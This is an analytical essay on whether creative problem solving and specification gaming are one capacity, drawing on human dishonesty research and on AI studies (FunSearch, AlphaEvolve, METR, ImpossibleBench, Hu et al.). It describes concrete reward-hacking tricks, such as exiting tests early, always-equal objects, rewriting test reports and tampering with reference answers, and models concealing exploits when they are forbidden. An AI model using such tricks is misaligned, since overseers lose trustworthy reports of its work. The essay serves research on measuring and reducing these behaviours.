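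If someone had sorted the rows and then changed some of the numbers, each row's position would show roughly what its number used to be. Simonsohn and colleagues put back the values that the positions implied. The cheaters' average fell to about 6.95, and the difference between the groups was no longer significant (p = 0.18 or 0.29, depending on how they filled in the uncertain values). They also applied the same 13 reductions to randomly chosen cheaters a million times, and almost none of these trials made the two groups as similar as the correction had.

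Even with sound data, the finding would have been weak evidence of cause and effect, because the study compared people who chose to cheat with people who chose not to. The two groups may already have differed in creativity before the coin toss.

Harvard, where Gino was a professor, investigated four of her papers, including this one. Data Colada reports that the journals retracted all four and that the investigation found direct evidence of data tampering. The bloggers add that, as far as they know, none of her co-authors helped collect the data. The Harvard Crimson reports that Gino denies all the allegations of misconduct. She sued Harvard in 2023, and the university later revoked her tenure. *Federal Judge Sides With Harvard, Ends Francesca Gino's Tenure Lawsuit* (Chen, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge ruled against her, finding that no reasonable jury could conclude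 that the university had acted dishonestly or without a reasonable basis.

The 2012 paper with Ariely was not one of the four. Harvard asked the journal that published it to retract a different article by Gino, from 2020. The 2012 experiments still deserve caution. Data Colada added a fifth post to its series on Gino's work in November 2026, so the list of papers in question may still grow. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (2026), the same bloggers also alleged fraud in a 2002 study of procrastination that Ariely co-authored. These allegations don't show that the 2012 data are false, but readers who want to rely on the 2012 results should look for support from other researchers.

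### A larger experiment

Reis, Pfister and colleagues (2023), in *Creative thinking does not promote dishonesty*, tested 450 people online, in three groups of 150. Each participant secretly chose a number from 1 to 8, then saw a random number on the screen and earned 50 pence by reporting that the two matched, which nobody could check. For about ten minutes, one group then thought of uses for a pen and a bottle, another looked for a word that linked three others, and the third sorted stimuli by a fixed rule. All three groups then played the number game again.

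Honest players would report a match one time in eight, or 12.5 percent. The researchers' regression implies that about 27 percent reported a match the first time and 48 percent the second. If *q* is the share of people without a match who lied about it, and nobody with a match denied it, then

reported matches = 0.125 + 0.875*q*.

This puts *q* at about 16 percent in the first game and 41 percent in the second. Dishonesty therefore rose a great deal, but by a similar amount in all three groups. The researchers also found no relation between dishonesty and scores on a separate test of verbal creativity.

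The title claims slightly more than the results support. The regression compares the rise in the odds of reporting a match after creative thinking with the rise after sorting by a rule. The published coefficient and its standard error give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.6 to 2.0 for the ratio of the two, where 1 means no difference. The experiment is therefore compatible with no effect or a moderate effect in either direction, though it makes a large, dependable effect less likely. Reis and colleagues also note that studies in other fields have failed to replicate effects of the sentence-unscrambling method that Gino and Ariely used.

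### What remains without the disputed papers

PsyPost's *More creative people tend to also be more unethical* reports that *Creativity and unethicality* (Storme, Celik and Myszkowski, 2021), a meta-analysis of 36 studies, found a positive link between the two, however the studies measured creativity. There were too few studies to test explanations of the link. The analysis appeared before the 2023 retraction, so it would need to be repeated without the withdrawn data. Even the direction of the link is open to dispute, since another meta-analysis found that more ethical behavior went with greater creativity.

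Individual studies suggest that the link between creativity and unethical behaviour depends on who is tested and how. In three studies reported in *The Gray Side of Creativity*, Mai, Ellis and Welsh (2015) found that a creative personality predicted unethical behaviour only when something in the situation had activated it. Research reviewed by Reis and colleagues linked creativity to misbehaviour at work only in people who did not see being moral as an important part of who they were.

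Self-reports are a particular problem. In a 2022 study described by Reis and colleagues, Karolina Ścigała and colleagues found that people who rated themselves as creative were more likely to lie in the number game, but people who did well on creativity tests were less likely to. Perhaps boastful people exaggerate both their creativity and their luck in the game. Gino and Ariely controlled for narcissism in their fourth experiment because narcissists tend to think highly of their own creativity, but the personality measures in their experiments were all self-reports.

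Judging by the undisputed papers, people who see themselves as creative may tend to break slightly more rules, at least in some circumstances. There is no good evidence that thinking creatively for a few minutes makes people dishonest, or that cheating makes them creative.

### Children and loopholes

A parent tells a child to put the tablet down. The child lays it on the table and keeps watching. She has obeyed the instruction literally, but she knows it isn't what her parent meant.

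Sophie Bridgers, Tomer Ullman and colleagues call this loophole behaviour and have studied how it develops. Parents' reports suggest that it starts at about age five or six. Children expect a loophole to get them into less trouble than open refusal, and they expect other children to use one when a child and a parent want different things. They also improve at inventing loopholes as they get older.

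A loophole can be attractive because it brings a milder response than open refusal. Suppose watching for longer is worth 5 to the child, the punishment for open refusal is worth −6, and the sigh and warning that follow a loophole are worth −2.

| Choice | Value of watching | Trouble | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse | 5 | −6 | −1 |
| Use the loophole | 5 | −2 | 3 |

The child benefits from the loophole because she and her parent want different things, the wording allows it, and her parent punishes loopholes less severely than refusal. If she were tired of the programme, she would have no reason to keep watching and would obey. If her parent punished loopholes as severely as refusal, obeying would again be her best choice.

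An optimizer can be in much the same position. The boat in CoastRunners was rewarded for hitting targets and faced no penalty for ignoring the race, not even one as mild as a sigh. Loophole behaviour is a closer human counterpart to specification gaming than lying about a die roll, because the child using a loophole satisfies the literal request and the liar does not.

Unlike the boat, the child has to understand what her parent meant in order to pretend that she took it differently. A toddler who puts the tablet on the table because she misheard is not using a loophole. The boat was more like that toddler, since it had no access to what the designers meant and so could not pretend to misunderstand it.

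### What carries over to optimizers

Gino and Ariely's explanation needs someone who wants to think well of herself, and a genetic algorithm has no self-image to protect. Another of their tasks shows how much this matters. Participants saw dots in a square for one second and said whether there were more on the left or the right. They earned 0.5 cents each time they answered "left" and 5 cents each time they answered "right", whether or not the answer was correct. If the right side really had more dots in half of the 200 trials, an honest and accurate person would earn

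100 × $0.05 + 100 × $0.005 = $5.50.

Someone who always answered "right" would earn $10. Psychologists find the task interesting because most people can't bring themselves to do this. A reinforcement learner with the same payments would soon answer "right" every time. It would need no excuse and hardly any ingenuity, because it would only have to learn which of two buttons paid more.

The experiments on dishonesty therefore mostly study what weakens people's restraint against it. An ordinary optimizer never had that restraint, so evidence that creativity weakens it in people doesn't help explain how optimizers find exploits.

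Flexible search under a weakly enforced rule is a better candidate. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 breaks an unenforced rule and scores well. The chance that a search finds at least one in *n* independent tries is

1 − 0.999ⁿ,

or about 10 percent after 100 tries and 99 percent after 5,000. The same formula applies to a rare discovery. Anyone or anything that considers more possibilities is more likely to come across both, without any special taste for breaking rules. But a person can think of a way to cheat and decide against it, while an optimizer keeps whatever scores best.

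### Why a correlation across people can't show a single ability

The evidence for a correlation between creativity and finding loopholes is mixed, and even a strong correlation across people would not establish that they are the same ability.

Confidence or a liking for unusual ideas could make someone better at both inventing things and getting round rules, even if the two depended on different abilities. Similarly, good runners tend to be better than average at swimming because fitness helps with both, but the skills are still different, and a marathon runner may be unable to swim.

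A pattern that holds across people can fail within each of them. Fast typists usually make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but a typist who speeds up will probably make more. To learn whether two abilities are the same, we would need to change one of them in a person and see what happened to the other. Reis and colleagues tried to change how people thought, but they measured willingness to lie, not skill at finding loopholes.

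Even a correlation of zero would not show that the abilities are separate, because people don't use every ability they have. A tax inspector may be very good at spotting gaps in the tax code and still fill in her own return honestly.

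## Are creative problem solving and specification gaming one capacity?

If an optimizer could notice loopholes without using them, its designers might be able to remove its exploits and keep its discoveries. Researchers can test this by giving a program the same hundred tasks twice, with different instructions, and counting the differences in its behavior.

### Three theses

There are three main possibilities:

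1. One capacity. The system has a single ability to find high-scoring solutions that its designers did not anticipate. Whether a given solution is a discovery or an exploit depends only on whether the objective matches designer intent.
2. Shared search with separable selection. The same search finds both kinds of solution, but a further step determines which ones the system pursues or delivers. Designers can change this step without weakening the search.
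3. Two capacities. Solving problems properly and finding exploits draw on different abilities, so a system could lose either and keep the other.

Each answer has different consequences for a designer who wants fewer exploits. If there is one capacity, she has to repair the objective or the environment, or else weaken the search, which would mean fewer discoveries as well as fewer exploits. If selection is separable, she can also change what the system does with the exploits it finds. If there are two capacities, she might be able to remove the ability to find exploits without harming creative problem solving.

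Some programs use a separate piece of code to select among candidates. Cicero, Meta's program for the negotiation game Diplomacy, wrote several candidate messages that were honest about its plans, and a filter rejected any that would put it at a disadvantage. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop it, told Dharna and colleagues that the filter sometimes rejected every candidate, so Cicero sent nothing to the player it was about to betray. The developers could presumably have changed the filter without retraining the part that wrote the messages. A filter can reject messages without having intentions, so separable selection doesn't require an agent.

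Sims's program selected only by score, keeping whatever moved fastest. It had no further step for him to adjust, so the one-capacity thesis is true of it almost by construction. The thesis is more open to dispute for systems that can use information beyond a score, such as language models that can read instructions.

### Move 37 and the Lego block

AlphaGo played Move 37, an unconventional shoulder hit, in the second game of its 2016 series against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Silver, who was there, recalls that some players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot, another DeepMind researcher, watched from London with a colleague who knew Go well and was explaining the moves. The colleague paused, then tried to work out why AlphaGo had played there. Lanctot says they spent the next hour or two unsure how the game would go. AlphaGo won, and players now regard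 the move as reasonable.

Krakovna and colleagues, writing for DeepMind in 2020, compare Move 37 with the robot arm that flipped a red Lego block instead of stacking it on a blue one. The arm was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. A fuller specification would also have required the top face to be above the bottom one, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. They argue that the same kind of ingenuity produced both results, and that it leads to something like Move 37 when the specification is correct and something like the flipped block when it is not. They place such solutions on a spectrum and say there is no objective way to distinguish between them.

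They also point out that the flip can be a good result. Someone testing a learning algorithm wants to know whether it can achieve the objective it is given, and the flip shows that it can find a new way to do so, although this doesn't help someone who needs the blocks stacked.

The same program's solution can count as an exploit or a discovery, depending on what its designers wanted. If the engineers had wanted to paint the underside of the red block, flipping it would have been a quick and sensible solution. If DeepMind had wanted a program that taught beginners the conventional style, Move 37 would have been a fault. This dependence on the designers' aims follows from the definitions of "exploit" and "discovery", but the one-capacity thesis makes a further claim about the ability that produced the solution.

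The contrast is weak evidence for that further claim, because AlphaGo and the Lego agent were different programs that learned different tasks. AlphaGo also had little opportunity to produce an exploit, because its objective was what its designers wanted, to win at Go. Almost any legal move that helped it win would have served their intent.

The specification's correctness also rises from low to high along the spectrum, but a single faulty specification can produce results at both ends. In the earlier example of five gaits, rewarding speed produced both a topple that the designer rejected and a crawl that she welcomed. Anyone who holds the one-capacity thesis therefore has to say that the objective matches intent for some solutions and not for others.

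Dharna and colleagues state the thesis more broadly. They describe powerful optimization as "agnostic to human intent" and say it doesn't distinguish a brilliant insight from a clever loophole. They support this with cases in which different methods found similar exploits. For example, reinforcement learning later produced bodies that exploited their shape much as Sims's evolved towers had. These cases are good evidence that exploits don't depend on a particular algorithm, but finding both exploits and discoveries in one system would help show that they come from the same ability.

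### Discoveries and exploits from the same system

FunSearch, the system that improved the lower bound for cap sets, produced both creative problem solving and specification gaming. For the cap set problem, it evolved priority functions, which are programs that give each point in the grid a number. The system used these numbers to build a set with no three points on a line.

A simple priority function shows what the search was looking for. Suppose each coordinate of a point is 0, 1 or 2, and three points are on a line if, in every coordinate, their values are all the same or all different. A function that prefers points without a 2 produces the set of all points made of 0s and 1s. Any three of these must differ in some coordinate, where two will agree and the third won't, so they can't be on a line. In *n* dimensions the set has

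2^n

points. This is the best possible result in two dimensions, where it gives 4 points, but in three dimensions it gives 8 when 9 are possible. To do better, the function has to use a less obvious pattern.

Alex Novikov, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the language models his team used were very simple and had no advanced knowledge of the problem. He attributes the creativity to hill climbing, keeping changes that raise the score and building on them. But he also lists exploits the team saw over time. Some programs altered their input or the global variables, and others returned complex numbers where the scoring code expected ordinary ones. His list also includes the program that altered the reference answer in the computer's memory.

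The discovery and the exploit came from the same system but perhaps not from the same run, which slightly weakens the example. Novikov doesn't say that the tampering happened during the work on cap sets, and it probably didn't, since an evaluator can check a cap set and count its points without a stored answer.

AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system that uses language models to evolve programs, showed a similar pattern over many more runs. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who used it for three months and created more than 2,300 experiments. The mathematicians found new solutions to several problems and published papers about them, but they also saw AlphaEvolve often exploit their scoring functions. One reported that AlphaEvolve had created a new class called "list" and "updated the meaning of length". If a scoring function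 measures a solution by its reported length, an object that returns a false length can score well however little it contains.

AlphaEvolve could not edit the scoring function, so the program changed what the function measured. Another user said that when an experiment seemed to be doing well, it was often cheating. The interviews show that users got both kinds of result, but the researchers did not report what proportion of the experiments produced exploits.

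The mathematicians mostly dealt with exploits by changing the objective, which is the approach the one-capacity thesis implies. These changes could also affect discoveries. One user wanted to slice every edge of a shape with as few hyperplanes, or flat cuts, as possible. Scoring by the number of cuts gave the search too little to improve on, so a member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested giving partial credit to sets of cuts that missed some edges, with a high penalty for each miss. The user had pointed out that slicing 99 percent of the edges is a very different problem from slicing all of them. Partial credit could help the search toward a real solution, but too low a penalty would reward near misses instead.

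Anthropic's November 2025 announcement of Claude Opus 4.5 described a benchmark in which the model acts as an airline's service agent. A customer wanted to change a basic economy booking, which the airline's rules did not allow, and the benchmark counted refusal as the correct response. The model instead found that it could upgrade the customer's cabin first and then change the flights. This helped the customer, but the benchmark scored it as a failure because its designers had not foreseen it.

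The low score means this was not an exploit of the benchmark. It still looks like a loophole, since each step obeyed the airline's rules but the combination got around a restriction. Whether an airline would object might depend on whether it cared more about keeping cheap tickets unchangeable or about selling upgrades. Anthropic presented the case as creative problem solving, but acknowledged that finding a way around intended constraints could count as reward hacking in other contexts. The model would probably have searched for a solution in the same way even if the airline had minded.

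These cases make it plausible that the same search produces both discoveries and exploits, but they don't prove it, because one system can have several abilities. FunSearch's language model may have used knowledge of patterns to write a priority function and knowledge of Python to tamper with memory. Researchers could test this by training a model without material about how Python stores data. If the model tampered less but found equally good cap sets, at least some of the knowledge would be separate.

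### Recognising an exploit

Selection is separable only if the system has some way to distinguish exploits from proper solutions. Sims's program had none, but language models are trained on a great deal of text about cheating, which could give them one.

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model still recognised exploits after learning to use them. They trained four small open-weight models on hard programming problems, with tests that three known tricks could fool. One trick ends the test process and reports success before any test can fail. Another returns an object that evaluates as equal to whatever the test compares it with. A stricter evaluator, not used in training, ran each program separately and compared its output with the right answer. They counted a submission as an exploit only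 if it contained one of the tricks, passed the ordinary tests and failed the stricter ones.

They then asked one of the trained models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, six multiple-choice questions about the tricks, 48 times each. It still identified them as reward hacks. But when the researchers asked about code that the model itself was considering, it sometimes answered that the trick would prevent reward hacking. It did not give such answers to factual questions about the same code.

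A model can therefore classify exploits correctly in general and still fail to apply that knowledge to its own work. The result only partly supports separability. The model had enough information to reject its exploits, but training had not led it to use that information.

Misunderstanding the task also probably doesn't explain some exploits by larger models. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, describes models that changed tests or scoring code to get higher scores. METR had tried its tasks on people and language-model agents to check that the instructions were clear.

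### Do instructions change the rate?

If selection is separable, telling a model not to exploit should reduce its exploits without making it worse at solving problems. *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results* describes a small test of the first part of this prediction, using OpenAI's o3 on a task from METR's collection of AI research problems. A language model judged that o3 exploited the task in all ten runs. Clarifying the instructions did not reduce the exploits, but adding an instruction with more detail about the situation reduced them to three in ten runs.

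If the instruction had made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 3 times in 1,000. But the experiment used a single task, and the model showed signs of detecting that it was being evaluated, so the new instruction may have changed what it inferred the evaluator was looking for. The other seven runs looked like genuine attempts, though such attempts can still fail.

In a larger experiment, *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took existing programming tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might specify a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. No program can follow the instructions and pass, so every pass is an exploit. For tasks taken from real software projects, they also checked that the original correct solution failed the new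 tests.

The researchers compared four prompts on short programming problems. All four told the model not to modify the tests. The loosest also asked it to pass every test, and the strictest told it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. In a separate experiment on larger software projects, they let the model end the task by asking for human help. The table gives the percentage of impossible tasks on which each model used an exploit.

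| Tasks | Change | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short problems | Loose prompt to strictest prompt | GPT-5 | 92 | 1 |
| Short problems | Loose prompt to strictest prompt | o3 | over 85 | 33 |
| Software projects | Looser prompt to strict prompt | GPT-5 | 66 | 54 |
| Software projects | Looser prompt to strict prompt | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55 | 50 |
| Software projects | Option to ask for human help | GPT-5 | 54 | 9 |
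| Software projects | Option to ask for human help | o3 | 49 | 12 |

The choice of prompt made no statistically significant difference to performance on the original short problems, which do have proper solutions. The option to ask for help reduced performance on the original software tasks by a relatively small amount, though it did much less to reduce exploits by Claude Opus 4.1. Separable selection would predict these results, at least for the models that responded strongly.

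The larger effects may depend on giving the model an acceptable way to finish without passing the tests, as both the strictest prompt and the option to ask for help did. One of the looser prompts did not ask the model to pass the tests, but GPT-5 and o3 still used exploits on more than 85 percent of the short problems.

Zhong and colleagues also found a sign that the same search produces both solutions and exploits. When they let models submit several times and told them which tests had failed, the average pass rate on the original software tasks rose from 80 to 83 percent, and the average exploit rate on the impossible versions rose from 33 to 38 percent.

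### Is an instruction part of the objective?

A defender of the one-capacity thesis can reply that a new instruction gives the model a new objective, and that GPT-5 found a good way to meet it, as it always does. On this view, the fall from 92 to 1 percent is like the result of retraining the tokamak controller without the extra coils, in that the problem changed and the search found a different solution.

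This reply depends on what "objective" means. If it means the score that the system is selected or trained on, the instruction did not change it. The test suite stayed the same, and nobody retrained the model between prompts. Something other than the objective must then have affected which solution the model delivered, so the strict version of the thesis is false for these models. If "objective" means whatever the model is currently trying to achieve, the thesis can still be true, but it becomes very hard to refute, because any instruction that removed exploits and kept the proper solutions would count as a change of objective.

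The difference between an instruction and a score also matters in practice, because the two can conflict. Hu and colleagues gave their models one of five prompts throughout training, all of which described the tricks. One asked the model to use them, and another said that only dangerously misaligned AIs would do so. Training always rewarded passing the ordinary tests, by whatever means. Forbidding exploits delayed and modestly reduced them, but the models still learned them.

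Some models also became less open about their exploits when the prompt prohibited them. Another language model read the reasoning that accompanied each exploit. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B acknowledged the exploit in 98 percent of cases when the prompt requested exploits, but in only 0.7 percent when the prompt prohibited them, and then it usually didn't mention the exploit at all. Gemma-3-12B still acknowledged the exploit in 88.6 percent of cases when told not to use exploits.

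The models in *ImpossibleBench* had finished training, so they received no reward for exploits during the test, whereas the models in the 2026 experiment received a reward for each successful exploit over 500 rounds of training. An instruction may therefore affect selection in a finished model but lose much of its influence if training keeps rewarding the opposite behavior. If so, designers can change selection without changing the search, but training on the objective can still change selection too.

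### Ability and use

A low exploit rate doesn't show that a model lacks the ability. Hu and colleagues took several examples of code from an agent that had learned to exploit the tests and gave them to models they had not trained. After seeing three to ten examples of a trick that rewrites test reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro used it in 69 to 77 percent of its submissions. GPT-5.5, although a strong programmer, used it in fewer than 1 percent.

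But GPT-5.5 was more likely to use an exploit after its first attempt failed and it saw the error messages. It did so in 14.5 percent of such cases after seeing three examples, and 24.9 percent after seeing ten. It evidently had the ability before the failure.

The same project gives some support to the two-capacity thesis. When the prompt described the tricks, the small models learned to pass nearly all their tests by exploiting them, while their rate of proper solutions stayed near zero. However, the models didn't have to discover the tricks, and ending a test process takes only one line of code. Using a known exploit clearly differs from solving a hard problem, but inventing a new exploit may draw on the same capacity.

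This also affects how creative such exploits are. An object that compares as equal to everything would have been ingenious the first time somebody thought of it, but a language model trained on descriptions of the trick may only be reproducing it.

### The measurement that would help decide

A better test would record proper solutions and exploits on the same tasks, with and without an instruction not to exploit. In an invented example, a model attempts 100 tasks. Without the instruction, it solves 60 properly, exploits 20 and fails 20. The table shows three possible results of adding the instruction.

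| Result | Solved properly | Exploited | Failed or reported a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| With instruction: same solutions | 60 | 2 | 38 |
| With instruction: fewer solutions | 45 | 2 | 53 |
| With instruction: more solutions | 75 | 2 | 23 |

A result of 60 proper solutions and 2 exploits would support separability. The instruction would have removed 18 exploits without reducing the number of proper solutions, and the model would have failed, or reported a problem, on those 18 tasks. A result of 45 and 2 would suggest that the two capacities are linked, because whatever suppressed the exploits also removed 15 proper solutions. A result of 75 and 2 would mean that exploits had been taking the place of proper solutions the model could have found.

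A hundred tasks is a small sample for this purpose. If we treat the two sets of attempts as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for a fall from 60 to 45 runs from about 1 to 29 tasks, so the true drop could be tiny or very large. Even if the number of proper solutions stayed at 60, the interval would extend about 14 tasks in each direction. Comparing the results task by task would narrow it. If five tasks went from solved to unsolved and five went the other way, the interval would extend only about 6 tasks in each direction.

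A fall to 45 would also have several possible explanations. The instruction might have made the model less likely to try unusual methods, which would fit the one-capacity thesis. But a long instruction might also interfere with its problem solving, so the experimenters should include a harmless instruction of the same length for comparison. Or the model might have started to reject proper solutions by mistake. Hu and colleagues found this problem when they used separate models to check submissions. These models blocked most exploits, but even the ones that let almost none through rejected some genuine solutions. In that case, the fall would result from poor selection, and a better checker could reduce it without any change to the search.

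If a model forbidden to exploit its tasks solved 60 properly and exploited 2, that would not show that the same search finds both solutions and exploits. Two separate capacities would produce the same result if the prohibition suppressed only the one for exploits. To distinguish these possibilities, experimenters could give the model more attempts and see whether exploits and proper solutions increase together, as they did when Zhong's team allowed several submissions. They could also ask the model to exploit the tasks. If it then exploited 70, the prohibition, rather than a lack of ability, would explain why it had exploited only 2 before.

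### How close the published results come

*ImpossibleBench* comes closest to this test, but it measures the two columns on different tasks. It counts exploits on tasks with no proper solution, where an honest model can only give up or report the contradiction, and proper solutions on the original tasks. A model that resists cheating when the tests are obviously wrong might still take a shortcut when a proper solution exists but is hard to find. The prompts produced no significant difference on the original tasks, but a moderate loss could go undetected, as in the invented example.

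Hu and colleagues have the better design for measuring both columns, because their two evaluators can separate exploits from proper solutions on the same task. But the small models they trained under different instructions solved almost none of the problems properly, so an instruction could hardly reduce that number. Testing a stronger model with the same evaluators, on problems it can often solve, would come much closer to the comparison in the table.

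Even that experiment wouldn't measure the originality of the proper solutions, because a routine repair and a brilliant one both pass the tests and so count equally. Suppose 12 of the 60 proper solutions are unusual before the instruction, and only 3 of 60 are afterwards. The result would still be 60 and 2, although the model had lost most of its creative solutions. Dharna and colleagues describe the problem as aligning models with human values without diminishing their creativity, and a pass rate can't show whether an instruction has done that.

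Experimenters could ask programmers who don't know which instruction the model received to rate how original each solution is. They could also run many searches on problems with room for improvement, such as cap sets, with and without an instruction not to exploit loopholes, and compare the largest valid sets as well as the number of exploits. A model that avoided anything unusual might not have written the program that led the FunSearch team to discover a symmetry.
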